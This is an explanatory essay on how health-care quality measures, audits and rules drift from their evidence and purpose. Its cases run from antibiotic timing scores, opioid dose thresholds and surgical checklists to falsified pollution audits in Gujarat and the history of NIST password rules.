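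The Detroit group repeated its study under the six-hour limit. The table gives the results from *Time to Antibiotics for Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Daas, Sanchez and colleagues, 2012). The group selected patients slightly differently this time, so its figures for 2003 and 2005 do not quite match its earlier ones.

| January to June of | Limit in force | Admission diagnosis confirmed | First dose within six hours | Antibiotics started per patient |
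|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 8 hours | 75.5% | 81.8% | 1.45 |
| 2005 | 4 hours | 60.1% | 80.4% | 1.68 |
| 2008 | 6 hours | 64.3% | 90.6% | 1.81 |

The hospital's score improved, but the accuracy of its diagnoses did not recover. The doctors may have formed a habit of treating early, or the four-hour rule may never have been the main cause of the decline.

In the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Robert Wachter and colleagues (2008) made five recommendations for future measures. The first concerns the denominator, the group of patients a measure counts. Everyone in the CMS study was known to have pneumonia, so Wachter and colleagues advised developers to be very cautious about applying such results to people who have no diagnosis yet.

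They also suggested scoring some measures in bands. *Thoughts on the 4 hour rule and other core measures* (doctorrw, 2008) relays a blog post in which Wachter gives the example of a band from 80 to 100 per cent. Fee's department could have come very close to that band by treating only patients it had diagnosed.

The other three recommendations are that developers should reassess a measure over time, minimise financial and intellectual bias, and include doctors who will have to follow the measure. Intellectual bias was a reasonable worry here, because CMS ran the study and then helped to set the measure.

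### Beta-blockers and insulin

The four-hour rule encouraged doctors to give a useful drug to the wrong people. *Quantity Over Quality* (Esposito, Selker and Salem, 2015) describes two other cases in which later trials found that the recommended treatment itself raised the risk of death.

Beta-blockers slow the heart, and doctors hoped they would prevent heart attacks during surgery on other parts of the body. In 1999 a Dutch team led by Don Poldermans stopped a trial early because the drugs appeared to save so many lives. A US federal agency then listed the treatment among "clear opportunities for safety improvement", the National Quality Forum put it on a list of 30 safe practices, and it became a quality measure.

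In 2008, however, a trial of more than 8,000 patients called POISE found that those who started a beta-blocker just before surgery had fewer heart attacks but more strokes, and 3.1 per cent died within 30 days, against 2.3 per cent on placebo. European and American guidelines continued to recommend the treatment. In 2012 Poldermans's own institution, Erasmus Medical Center, reported scientific misconduct in the Dutch trials. A 2013 analysis of trials with over 10,000 patients confirmed that starting the drugs before surgery increased deaths, and in 2014 European guidelines advised against doing so for most operations.

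In 2001 a trial in a surgical intensive care unit found that keeping patients' blood sugar close to normal with insulin reduced deaths. Blood sugar control became a scored measure for surgical patients, and two American societies recommended tight control for all critically ill patients, citing the highest grade of evidence. In 2009 a trial called NICE-SUGAR tested tight control in about 6,100 surgical and non-surgical intensive care patients. After 90 days, 27.5 per cent of patients under tight control had died, against 24.9 per cent of those with a looser target, and dangerously low blood sugar was much more common under tight control. The American College of Physicians advised against tight control in 2011.

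Esposito and colleagues put too much blame on the measures. The beta-blocker item in the Surgical Care Improvement Project, the national programme that scored hospitals on surgery, counted only patients already taking the drugs, for whom stopping suddenly is risky. The project's insulin item allowed blood sugar of up to 200 milligrams per decilitre after heart surgery, while the looser target in the NICE-SUGAR trial was 180. A hospital could therefore have scored full marks while giving the safer treatment. The trials are stronger evidence against the guidelines and lists of safe practices, which urged doctors to do more than the scored items required. Hospitals may still have exceeded the requirements to make sure they passed, but Esposito and colleagues give no evidence of how often this happened.

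### A cautious opioid threshold becomes a limit

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, wrote its 2016 opioid guideline as 12 voluntary recommendations, not as a measure. The recommendations were for primary care doctors treating adults with chronic pain, and did not cover cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care. *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022) reports that opioid prescriptions in the United States had increased fourfold between 1999 and 2010, as had deaths from overdoses involving prescription opioids.

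The CDC expressed doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), which convert any opioid into the amount of morphine with a similar effect. It said doctors starting a patient on opioids should avoid raising the dose to 90 MME a day "or carefully justify a decision" to do so, as quoted in Medical Economics. The number marked a point for extra care, since the risk of overdose rises with the dose and there is no clear threshold between safe and dangerous doses. *Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Rich, 2020) reports that the American Academy of Family Physicians withheld its full endorsement and was concerned, among other things, that the guideline's strong recommendations rested on limited or insufficient evidence.

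States then wrote numerical limits into law. Ten states had laws limiting opioid prescriptions for pain in 2016, and 39 had them by the end of 2019, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Laws Limiting the Prescribing or Dispensing of Opioids* (2021). Fourteen of the 39 capped the daily dose, at between 30 and 120 MME. The guideline was not the only cause. Route Fifty's *States Likely to Resist CDC Proposal Easing Opioid Access* (2022) notes that state policymakers were already devising restrictions when it came out.

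Insurers set limits too. *Commercial and public payer opioid analgesic prescribing policies*, a case study of eight insurers, found one limit of 45 MME, three of 50, and four of 90 or more. The CDC had told doctors to reassess benefits and risks at 50 MME a day, but the paper describes this as a recommended daily limit, so even researchers studying the limits presented the guideline as stricter than it was.

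Dowell helped write both versions of the guideline. She and her colleagues list the ways others misapplied it. The table shows some of these misapplications beside the original advice. The advice on how fast to reduce doses comes from *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy*.

| What the 2016 guideline advised | What some states, insurers and doctors did |
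|---|---|
| Think hard before raising a new patient's dose to 90 MME | Enforced a fixed threshold, including for people who had taken more for years |
| Lower the dose if harms outweigh benefits, by about 10 per cent a week or more slowly | Cut the dose quickly or stopped the drug at once |
| Exclude cancer treatment and palliative care | Applied the limits to these patients as well |
| Use the advice to support a doctor's judgement | Turned away patients who were taking opioids |

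### What happened to patients whose doses fell

Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues used insurance claims to imitate a trial in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (2022). They followed about 200,000 people who had been on stable doses of at least 50 MME and showed no sign of misuse. Over roughly ten months, 0.96 per cent of those whose dose stayed level had an overdose or a recorded episode of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The rate was 1.10 per cent among those whose doctors tapered the dose (lowered it in stages), or about one more case for every 670 people. Among patients who started at 200 MME or more, the rate was 1.25 per cent with a level dose and 1.64 per cent with tapering. There was no increase among those who started below 90 MME.

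In *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) compared 19,377 patients' hospital visits before a taper with their visits one to two years after it began. Visits for overdose or withdrawal rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 100 patients per year, and visits for mental health crises rose from 3.0 to 4.4. The researchers had expected fewer crises after tapering.

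The lower dose may not explain the rise in overdose and withdrawal, which was greatest among people whose dose was back near its old level a year later. People who had stopped opioids completely had no clear increase. Street opioids also became deadlier during these years, which would make later periods look worse whatever doctors did.

Tapering may help some patients. In *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025) studied 12,866 people in Southern California who had recently begun long-term treatment at high doses. Those whose doctors began to lower the dose within three months had about half the overdose risk of the others over the next year, although the comparison rests on only 75 people who overdosed. These patients were newer to high doses, and their health system, Kaiser Permanente, ran a programme to support safer prescribing.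 The result fits the original guideline, which asked doctors to hesitate before raising doses and to reduce them with care.

None of these studies separates patients who agreed to a lower dose from those who had no choice, so they can't show how much harm forced tapering did. Dowell and colleagues nevertheless conclude from wider evidence that misapplied policies contributed to untreated pain, withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behaviour. But the number of Americans who misused prescription opioids also fell, from 12.5 million in 2015 to 9.7 million in 2019, and prescribing fell faster after 2016. The guideline may have contributed to these gains, although prescribing had already been falling since 2012.

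### The 2022 revision

O'Reilly reports in *How the CDC's opioid prescribing guidance went astray* that three of the guideline's authors protested in 2019 against "hard limits and abrupt tapering". In its 2022 revision, the CDC moved most specific doses and durations out of the recommendations and into the notes that follow, which also give the reasons and exceptions. It also stated that nobody should use the recommendations as absolute limits.

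The CDC had received about 5,500 public comments on the draft. Some people feared that doctors would not know what to do without numbers, while others feared that legislators would copy any number they found. Burstin lists a lack of specificity among the things that make a guideline hard to turn into a measure. The agency removed specific numbers from its headline advice to make that advice harder to turn into a rule.

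The old threshold of 90 MME a day still appears, even in attempts to correct it. In April, AJMC (2026) published an explainer stating that the CDC's dose thresholds are not hard limits, but also that "a cap of 90" MME a day "is recommended". In June, *Pain patients caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say* (Olinger, 2026) reported complaints from doctors and advocates that government rules still leave some people with chronic pain without the relief they need.

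### Payment by score and the 2018 review

Meanwhile, Medicare was tying more money to scores. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, it began to pay hospitals incentives based on 25 measures. From October 2012 it also cut payments to hospitals where too many patients with heart failure, heart attacks or pneumonia were readmitted within 30 days, by up to 1 per cent in the first year and up to 3 per cent from the third. Esposito and colleagues cite research that traced many readmissions to poverty, mental illness and weak support at home, which hospitals can do little about. A study in Ontario judged fewer than one in five readmissions preventable. Large teaching hospitals and those serving poor areas were most likely to lose money.

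In 2018 the American College of Physicians, a professional society for doctors of internal medicine, assessed 86 measures that Medicare used to score doctors. It rated 32 (37 per cent) as valid, 30 (35 per cent) as not valid and 24 (28 per cent) as uncertain, according to its *ACP calls for a 'time out' to assess and revise approach* (2018). Of the 30 invalid measures, 19 lacked enough evidence. The measures' developers had often failed to specify exceptions properly, so a doctor could lose marks for not treating people who might not benefit. The College put the cost of reporting on performance at $15.4 billion a year, or about $40,000 per doctor.

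The College represents the people whom Medicare scores, and it judged the measures by its own criteria. It also found that leading American organisations disagreed about which measures were valid, so another reviewer might have counted differently. A measure that fails such a test is not necessarily harmful. Catherine MacLean, the review's lead author, told the Hospital for Special Surgery in New York that she and her colleagues supported quality measures, but that bad ones can do harm and waste time and money.

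### The case for measurement

Measurement gets hospitals to act. In Wisconsin, hospitals whose results became public started significantly more improvement work than 98 others that received a private report or none, according to The Hospitalist. Whether patients benefit is less certain. A 2008 review found 11 studies of how public reporting affected patients' outcomes, five of which found a positive effect.

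Care of pneumonia patients improved in some respects while hospitals were reporting their scores. At the Detroit hospital, the share of patients who had a blood test for bacteria before receiving antibiotics rose from 46.7 to 69.6 per cent between 2003 and 2005. By 2008 almost all American hospitals were checking pneumonia patients' oxygen levels, and Medicare retired that measure because it no longer distinguished one hospital from another. These changes are what supporters of scoring would expect, but they do not prove that scoring caused them.

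Those supporters also argue that critics misunderstand the purpose of a score. In *Clinical Guidelines and Performance Measures* (2010), Gregory Pawlson and Thomas Lee describe a measure as a tool for improving care across a population, not a rule for treating any one patient. Pawlson was an executive at the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which develops measures and advises users that a score of 100 per cent is not the goal. A study had warned that a blood pressure target for people with diabetes could lead doctors to overtreat some patients. Pawlson and Lee replied that average control was still far from optimal, and that finer exceptions, such as one for patients already taking adequate doses of three drugs, had not been feasible with the simple records available.

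The argument is sound if people use the scores in that way. Suppose 15 of every 100 eligible patients have good reasons not to get a treatment, and the records do not show those reasons. A hospital with perfect judgement would score 85, so one that scored 60 would probably have a problem worth investigating. But a hospital with sicker patients might have 25 such exceptions, and would score 75 with equally good judgement. If Medicare paid both hospitals more for every point up to 100, each could raise its income by treating patients who should not get the treatment.

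## How auditors check requirements, and when checking becomes box-ticking

Most audits, like Medicare's scoring of hospitals, rely on records rather than on watching people work. An auditor starts with a list of criteria, asks for records that should show whether the organisation meets them, reads a sample, talks to some staff and notes each mismatch. The organisation corrects what the auditor found and keeps its certificate, licence or payment. Some auditors also take measurements, such as the dust leaving a factory chimney, but few can observe the result the requirement is meant to achieve, such as fewer deaths.

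Auditors who read only a sample of records miss some honest mistakes. If 5 per cent of a hospital's records are faulty, an auditor who reads 20 chosen at random has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of finding no faults. With 60 records, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. But reading more records doesn't expose a record that is complete but false. If a nurse ticks a box for a check that nobody made, the auditor still finds the required tick.

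### How organisations make themselves auditable

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1999) that auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and government offices because of political demands for accountability and a change in how governments work. Governments ran fewer services directly and supervised more of them through regulators and organisations' own internal controls. Auditors cannot sit through thousands of lessons or operations, so they examine the system by which a school or hospital controls itself, which Power called the "control of control".

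An organisation without a system that auditors can check must build one by writing procedures, setting measurable targets and keeping minutes of its meetings. Michael Power found that organisations introduced quantitative performance measures to become "auditable", according to a summary by the London School of Economics, where he teaches. On this view, auditing changes how organisations work.

Power described two ways this can go wrong. An organisation may satisfy the auditors with a special office and a set of documents while everyone else carries on as before. Or the auditors' idea of good work may replace the staff's own. The anthropologists Cris Shore and Susan Wright experienced the second in British universities. In a 2026 interview about their book *Audit Culture*, they recall that pressure to attend to what auditors measured, such as efficiency savings, pulled them away from teaching,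 research and looking after students.

Academics who disliked being audited are not neutral witnesses, and Power's book explains how audits can distort work but does not measure how often they do. Critics also complained that it did not identify what makes these effects persist. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers that it is the audit trail, the chain of documents that lets an outsider reconstruct what happened. People who produce such a trail every day come to see this as part of doing the job properly, even if they doubt that audits work.

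### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between what an organisation formally does and what really happens. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish two kinds in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule does not produce the intended result.

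In the invented classroom example, a caretaker who makes up the carbon dioxide readings creates a policy–practice gap. If the caretaker takes every reading correctly and the school airs its rooms, but pupils fall ill as often as before, the gap is between means and ends.

An inspector with a meter can tell whether a school follows the rule, but not whether the rule prevents sickness. That requires comparing sickness in schools that follow the rule with sickness in schools that do not. Bromley and Powell argue that organisations face growing pressure to bring their practices into line with their policies, so the more important problem is now means–ends decoupling, in which organisations follow a policy that does not achieve its purpose. Stricter auditing can therefore improve compliance, at greater expense, without making the rule more effective.

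### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through in three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms the patient's identity, for instance, and the surgeon tells the others what might go wrong. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The rate of deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

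Governments acted quickly on this result. The United Kingdom began a national programme within weeks. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist and the three months after, more than 215,000 procedures in all. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the share who died in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the complication rate fell from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Chance could explain both changes.

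The checklist may still have prevented some deaths in Ontario. A fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about one life saved for every 1,700 operations, which is worth having if it is real. The estimate was compatible with anything from a fall of about 20 per cent in the odds of death to a rise of 3 per cent, but not with the near-halving in the eight hospitals. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since three fifths of them did not stay in hospital, but Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among inpatients or emergency cases either.

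Urbach and colleagues could not tell which kind of decoupling they had found. The checklist may have little effect on its own. The eight-hospital study had no control group, and its staff knew that researchers were watching, which may itself have improved their work. Most other studies with large effects had combined the checklist with team training, which Ontario did not require. Alternatively, Ontario's teams may not have used the checklist properly. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations from summer 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial that The Hospitalist summarised under the heading "Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely".

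Using the checklist properly might matter a great deal, but this is hard to prove. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, teams completed the whole checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death fell by about three quarters among patients whose checklists were complete and did not fall among the rest. But a team is more likely to skip items when a patient is bleeding heavily and there is no time, so the patients with incomplete checklists were probably sicker. Urbach and colleagues think this explains much of the difference.

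### What the cameras recorded

Researchers who watched operations confirmed Leape's suspicion. At a children's hospital, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) found in *Implementing a surgical checklist* that staff often skipped individual items. According to the blog Spread Good Practice (2012), staff checked only 4 of the 13 items in most cases. Colorado hospitals described the checklist as standard practice, but after observers recorded 854 operations in ten of them, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) judged compliance "suboptimal".

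The clearest comparison comes from a Copenhagen operating room fitted with cameras and microphones. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) scored 45 gynaecological operations from the recordings and compared the scores with what a nurse had ticked in each patient's electronic record. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items.

| Pause | Items done, on video | Items ticked, in the record |
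|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 40% | 80% |
| Before the first cut | 47% | 95% |
| Before the patient leaves | 57% | 92% |
| All three | 47% | 89% |

An item counted only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse silently reading the patient's allergies in the file did not count. Some of the missing items were probably checked this way, although the checklist exists largely to make teams share such information. But staff had agreed to be recorded, which should have made them more careful than usual. The study covers one room in one hospital.

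For five items at the first pause, including the check of the anaesthetic machine and the risk of heavy bleeding, 31 records had all five ticked and the other 14 had none. People who consider items one at a time would rarely produce so neat a split, so it looks as though staff ticked or skipped all five together. In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several health professionals said that colleagues marked the checklist as complete when it was not.

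The audit criterion matters as much as the honesty of the record. The Copenhagen teams held the first two pauses in all 45 operations. An auditor would correctly score them 100 per cent for pausing before the first cut, but 47 per cent for going through the items at that pause. A published figure for "use of the checklist" could refer to either measure.

### Auditors who work for the firms they audit

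Factory owners can gain much more from a false pollution reading than the few minutes hospital staff save with a false tick. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends a report to the state's pollution board. The High Court, which designed the scheme, foresaw conflicts of interest, so no audit firm could check the same factory for more than three years running, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

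The safeguards did not change who chose and paid the auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan persuaded the board to test another arrangement for two years. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment, which put about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random, under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate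 half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories audited under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect this. The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of these factories' readings as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and 7 per cent as above it. The engineers found 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit.

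The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so the false figures made the cleanest factories look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just inside the limit than to measure a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more pollution at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones, so better auditors in the new scheme cannot explain the improvement.

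Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and with extreme readings capped it was between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest factories cut pollution the most. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, so a regulator that counted only passes and failures would have concluded that the reform had achieved almost nothing. The share hardly rose because the board kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, which gave them reason to pollute less even if they stayed above it.

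Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that the payment had an effect of its own. Engineers repeated a fifth of the readings, so an auditor who faked readings on ten occasions would have had about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of an engineer repeating at least one of them. Auditors under both sets of rules still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters just for the visit.

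According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, Gujarat's pollution board cited it when revising its audit scheme in January 2015. The scheme now calls for auditors to be assigned at random. The national Environment Audit Rules, in force since August 2025, also provide for random selection. But the *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025) notes that the government left fees, payment and the method of assignment to later guidelines. At the end of 2025, the environment ministry was still choosing the agency that will certify auditors.

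In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, two Indian law students point out that under the rules a government officer's findings override a private auditor's when the two conflict, and that nobody has to publish the audits. An override could correct a dishonest audit, but it could also protect a factory with connections in the ministry. Publishing the audits would at least let outsiders see which had happened.

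### Certificates for management systems

Auditors who certify companies to international standards are chosen and paid by the companies they audit. The best known standards are ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management. A company with an ISO 14001 certificate has an environmental policy, sets itself objectives, writes procedures and reviews them. The standard contains no limit on emissions, so a company can meet every clause and still pollute heavily.

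Companies may also neglect the procedures they have written. The management scholar Olivier Boiral studied nine certified organisations for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) and found that much of what they did to meet the standard was ceremony for outsiders, with little connection to daily work. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed Chinese firms certified to the ISO quality standards and found that firms followed the standard more closely when their customers cared about it, monitored them and would punish lapses. All the firms were certified, so a buyer could not have told the careful ones from the careless ones by the certificate alone.

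Nine organisations and one survey cannot establish how common such neglect is, and studies of larger groups are more favourable to certification. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates complied better with clean air law than similar sites without them. They tried to adjust statistically for the possibility that companies that volunteer for certification are already more conscientious. If their estimate is right, certification does some good on average, even though some certificates mean very little.

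### Many precise rules or a few broad standards

Precise requirements treat people equally only if different inspectors reach the same verdict. *The Politics of Legalism* (John Braithwaite and Valerie Braithwaite, 1995) tested whether inspectors agree by comparing nursing-home inspection in the United States and Australia. American inspectors worked from hundreds of detailed federal rules. Since the late 1980s, Australian inspectors had used 31 broad standards about residents' lives, such as whether the home gave them privacy and a homelike place to live.

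Two inspectors who independently assessed the same home agreed more often under Australia's vague standards than under the American rules. The Braithwaites think this is because nobody can keep hundreds of rules in mind during a visit. Each American inspector checked their favourite rules and overlooked the rest, so a home's result depended on who inspected it. The Australians could consider every standard in turn, discuss it with residents and staff, and argue about it among themselves before deciding.

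Broad standards also leave less room for box-ticking. If a rule requires a weekly programme of group activities, a home can wheel ten sleeping residents into a room where someone is playing the piano and record ten participants. An inspector who has to decide whether residents have interesting things to do would notice that they were asleep.

Two inspectors can agree and both be wrong, however. The countries also differed in more than their rules. Australian inspectors spent a lot of time in conversation, and hurried or badly trained inspectors might apply broad standards arbitrarily, which precise rules are meant to prevent. Australia replaced this system with accreditation in 1997. The comparison is still a strong argument against adding another item to the checklist after every scandal, since each addition takes attention from the others.

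### What keeps a check close to reality

The false records in Gujarat and Copenhagen had different causes, so they need different remedies. In Gujarat, factories wanted false readings, and the auditors depended on the factories for their income. Paying auditors from a central fund removed much of the auditors' motive to falsify. It would not help in a Copenhagen operating room, where a nurse has to fill in a screen just before an operation begins.

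Hospitals have improved their use of checklists by changing the checklist and how staff learn to use it. ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised proper use of the checklist from 30 to 96 per cent of operations in two years. Staff helped adapt the list to their work and settled who should do what. The hospital had expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had never defined their role. In Switzerland, Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues (2022) tried a form of audit in which colleagues watch an operation and give the team immediate feedback. The observer sees the pause itself, and the team can use the feedback at its next operation.

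Penalties were one reason why honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat, where the board had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. But those penalties also gave factories a reason to want false readings. When penalties are heavy, the audited firm should therefore not be able to choose or dismiss its auditor. Where the aim is to help people improve, as in the Swiss project, a check without penalties gives them less reason to hide problems.

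Adding more checks of the same kind helps less than improving the checks. The Gujarat researchers also tested extra government inspections, which improved compliance only modestly, according to a summary of their grant on the database Grantome. The board had to inspect and threaten many more factories to get a few to clean up.

### The case for superficial compliance

One argument for keeping checklists despite this evidence is that habits can begin as empty gestures. The Copenhagen teams went through fewer than half of the items, but they stopped for the first two pauses in every operation, and it is easier to improve an existing pause than to introduce one. The habit does not form everywhere, though. Two years after the University Hospital Basel introduced its checklist, Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019) found that teams carried out the pause before the first cut in 96 to 100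 per cent of cases, but the closing pause, when the operation is over and people want to leave, in only 22 per cent.

Public promises can also bind those who made them without much thought. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert (2012) studied banks that had adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary code on the social and environmental risks of large projects. Some had signed up mainly for their reputation. Campaigners then judged the banks by what they had promised, and the banks gradually became committed to more than they had intended. This process depends on campaigners paying attention, and they watch a well-known bank more closely than a dye works in Surat.

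Box-ticking also creates a record, and even a false record leaves evidence and makes a particular person responsible. Møller and colleagues could measure the gap in Copenhagen only because nurses had ticked the boxes. An official in Gujarat could have become suspicious without leaving the office, because so many readings were just under the limit. A company that ignores its written procedure is also easier to sue than one without a written procedure, because the claimant can show that the company knew what it ought to do.

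These benefits depend on someone using the record. Gujarat's audit scheme had been running for 13 years when the experiment began, and the auditors were still not reporting honestly. The pollution board distrusted their reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so factories were paying for documents from which the board learned almost nothing. In Ontario the ministry did use the hospitals' figures. Patients could read in its published data that their hospital followed the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations, but nobody had checked whether the teams did what they had recorded.

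## Why requirements outlast the evidence behind them

Auditors check whether an organisation meets a requirement, but rarely have the authority to ask whether the requirement still makes sense. When the evidence changes, somebody else has to change the requirement, which usually takes much longer than updating the report it came from.

A panel can replace its report in a day by publishing a new one. By then, organisations may have copied a requirement from the old report into contracts, software, audit templates and training courses, with a different person responsible for each copy. Suppose a company has copied a rule into five places, and each person has a 70 per cent chance of correcting their copy within a year. If they act independently, the chance that all five are correct after a year is about 17 per cent (0.7⁵).

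Because of delays like these, countries kept using an old methane value in their accounts for years after the IPCC revised it, and US hospitals kept reporting four-hour antibiotic scores for 20 months after the limit changed. Password rules have lasted much longer.

### Where the password rules came from

In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, drafted password advice for US federal agencies, and NIST issued it the following year. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr looked for data to base the advice on, found none, and was under pressure to finish. Gizmodo reported that most of his research came from a white paper written in the 1980s.

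In a corrected edition of *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, Burr, Dodson and Polk (2006) measured a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. They used the mathematician Claude Shannon's work on the predictability of English text to estimate the strength of passwords that people choose for themselves, and warned readers to treat the result as a "very rough rule of thumb".

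On this estimate, an eight-character password had 18 bits. Requiring capital letters and symbols added 6, and rejecting common words added up to 6 more, for a total of up to 30. The second of NIST's four security levels limited an attacker's chance of guessing a password during its lifetime to 1 in 16,384 (2¹⁴), so a system with 30-bit passwords could allow about 65,000 wrong guesses (2³⁰ ÷ 2¹⁴). In one example, the system locked an account for a day after six wrong guesses and made users change their passwords every two years, which limited an attacker to 4,380 guesses. By the same arithmetic, users could have kept their passwords for almost 30 years.

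*Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) attributed the 90-day rule to the appendix on password strength, but the appendix has examples with changes every two years and every ten years, and none with changes every 90 days. Administrators had been making people change passwords regularly since the 1980s. NIST did not start this habit, but its authority probably helped to preserve it.

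Burr and colleagues also predicted that users would get round the rules by putting the capital letter at the start and the symbol at the end, or by replacing "s" with "$". If the rules made passwords look random, people would write them down and stick them to their monitors. Many organisations adopted the rules without these warnings.

### What happened when researchers tested the rules

The usual argument for regular password changes is that a thief who has stolen a password will be locked out when it expires. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this with old accounts from the University of North Carolina, where users had to choose a new password every three months. For 7,752 accounts, they worked out at least one earlier password and used a program to try small alterations to it, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2".

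With unlimited guesses on a stolen file, the program found the later password for 41 per cent of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. For 17 per cent, it needed fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on a live login page. These passwords already met the university's rules on letters, digits and symbols. NIST's estimate of strength was a poor guide to which accounts were safe. The program broke about 40 per cent of accounts in the highest-scoring fifth but only 22 per cent in the second-lowest fifth.

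The researchers left out 2,622 accounts, nearly all because they could not crack any useful earlier password, so the sample was skewed towards weak passwords. Even if their program had failed on every one of those accounts, it would have broken about 31 per cent of the total. Regular changes would still have shut out the thief in most cases, but everyone would have had to choose a new password four times a year. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable site without expiry, so they could not tell whether the rule also led people to choose weaker passwords.

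### The reversal and the rules that remained

British guidance dropped much of the old password advice in 2015. NIST largely followed it in June 2017, according to the security blog Bentham's Gaze. NIST wrote that systems "SHOULD NOT" require periodic password changes or mixtures of character types, but that they had to force a change if there was evidence that someone had stolen the password.

NIST's advice against password expiry rules was only a "should not", so an auditor could not record a breach against an organisation that kept its 90-day rule. Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions*, looked at the policies of 135 American and Canadian universities and colleges and found that password expiry and character rules were still common. They call this noncompliance, which is stricter than NIST's wording.

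NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, published in July 2025, banned both password composition rules and mandatory regular password changes with the words "SHALL NOT". This was 15 years after the North Carolina study of password expiry. Organisations that must conform to the guidelines can no longer keep the old rules, but other rule-makers had meanwhile written regular changes into new requirements.

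| Date | Who acted | Position on regular password changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | NIST | Discouraged |
| 2020 | Germany's Federal Office for Information Security | Discouraged, unless a company cannot detect stolen passwords |
| October 2024 | European Union | Required "at predefined intervals" for cloud providers and some other digital companies |
| March 2025 | Payment-card industry | Required every 90 days for some customer accounts, with alternatives |
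| July 2025 | NIST | Prohibited |

The European Union regulation does not fix the interval, so a company could choose a very long one. The next paragraph requires companies to use "state-of-the-art" methods of authentication where feasible. A security manager who follows current expert advice on those methods will have trouble explaining why an interval is required.

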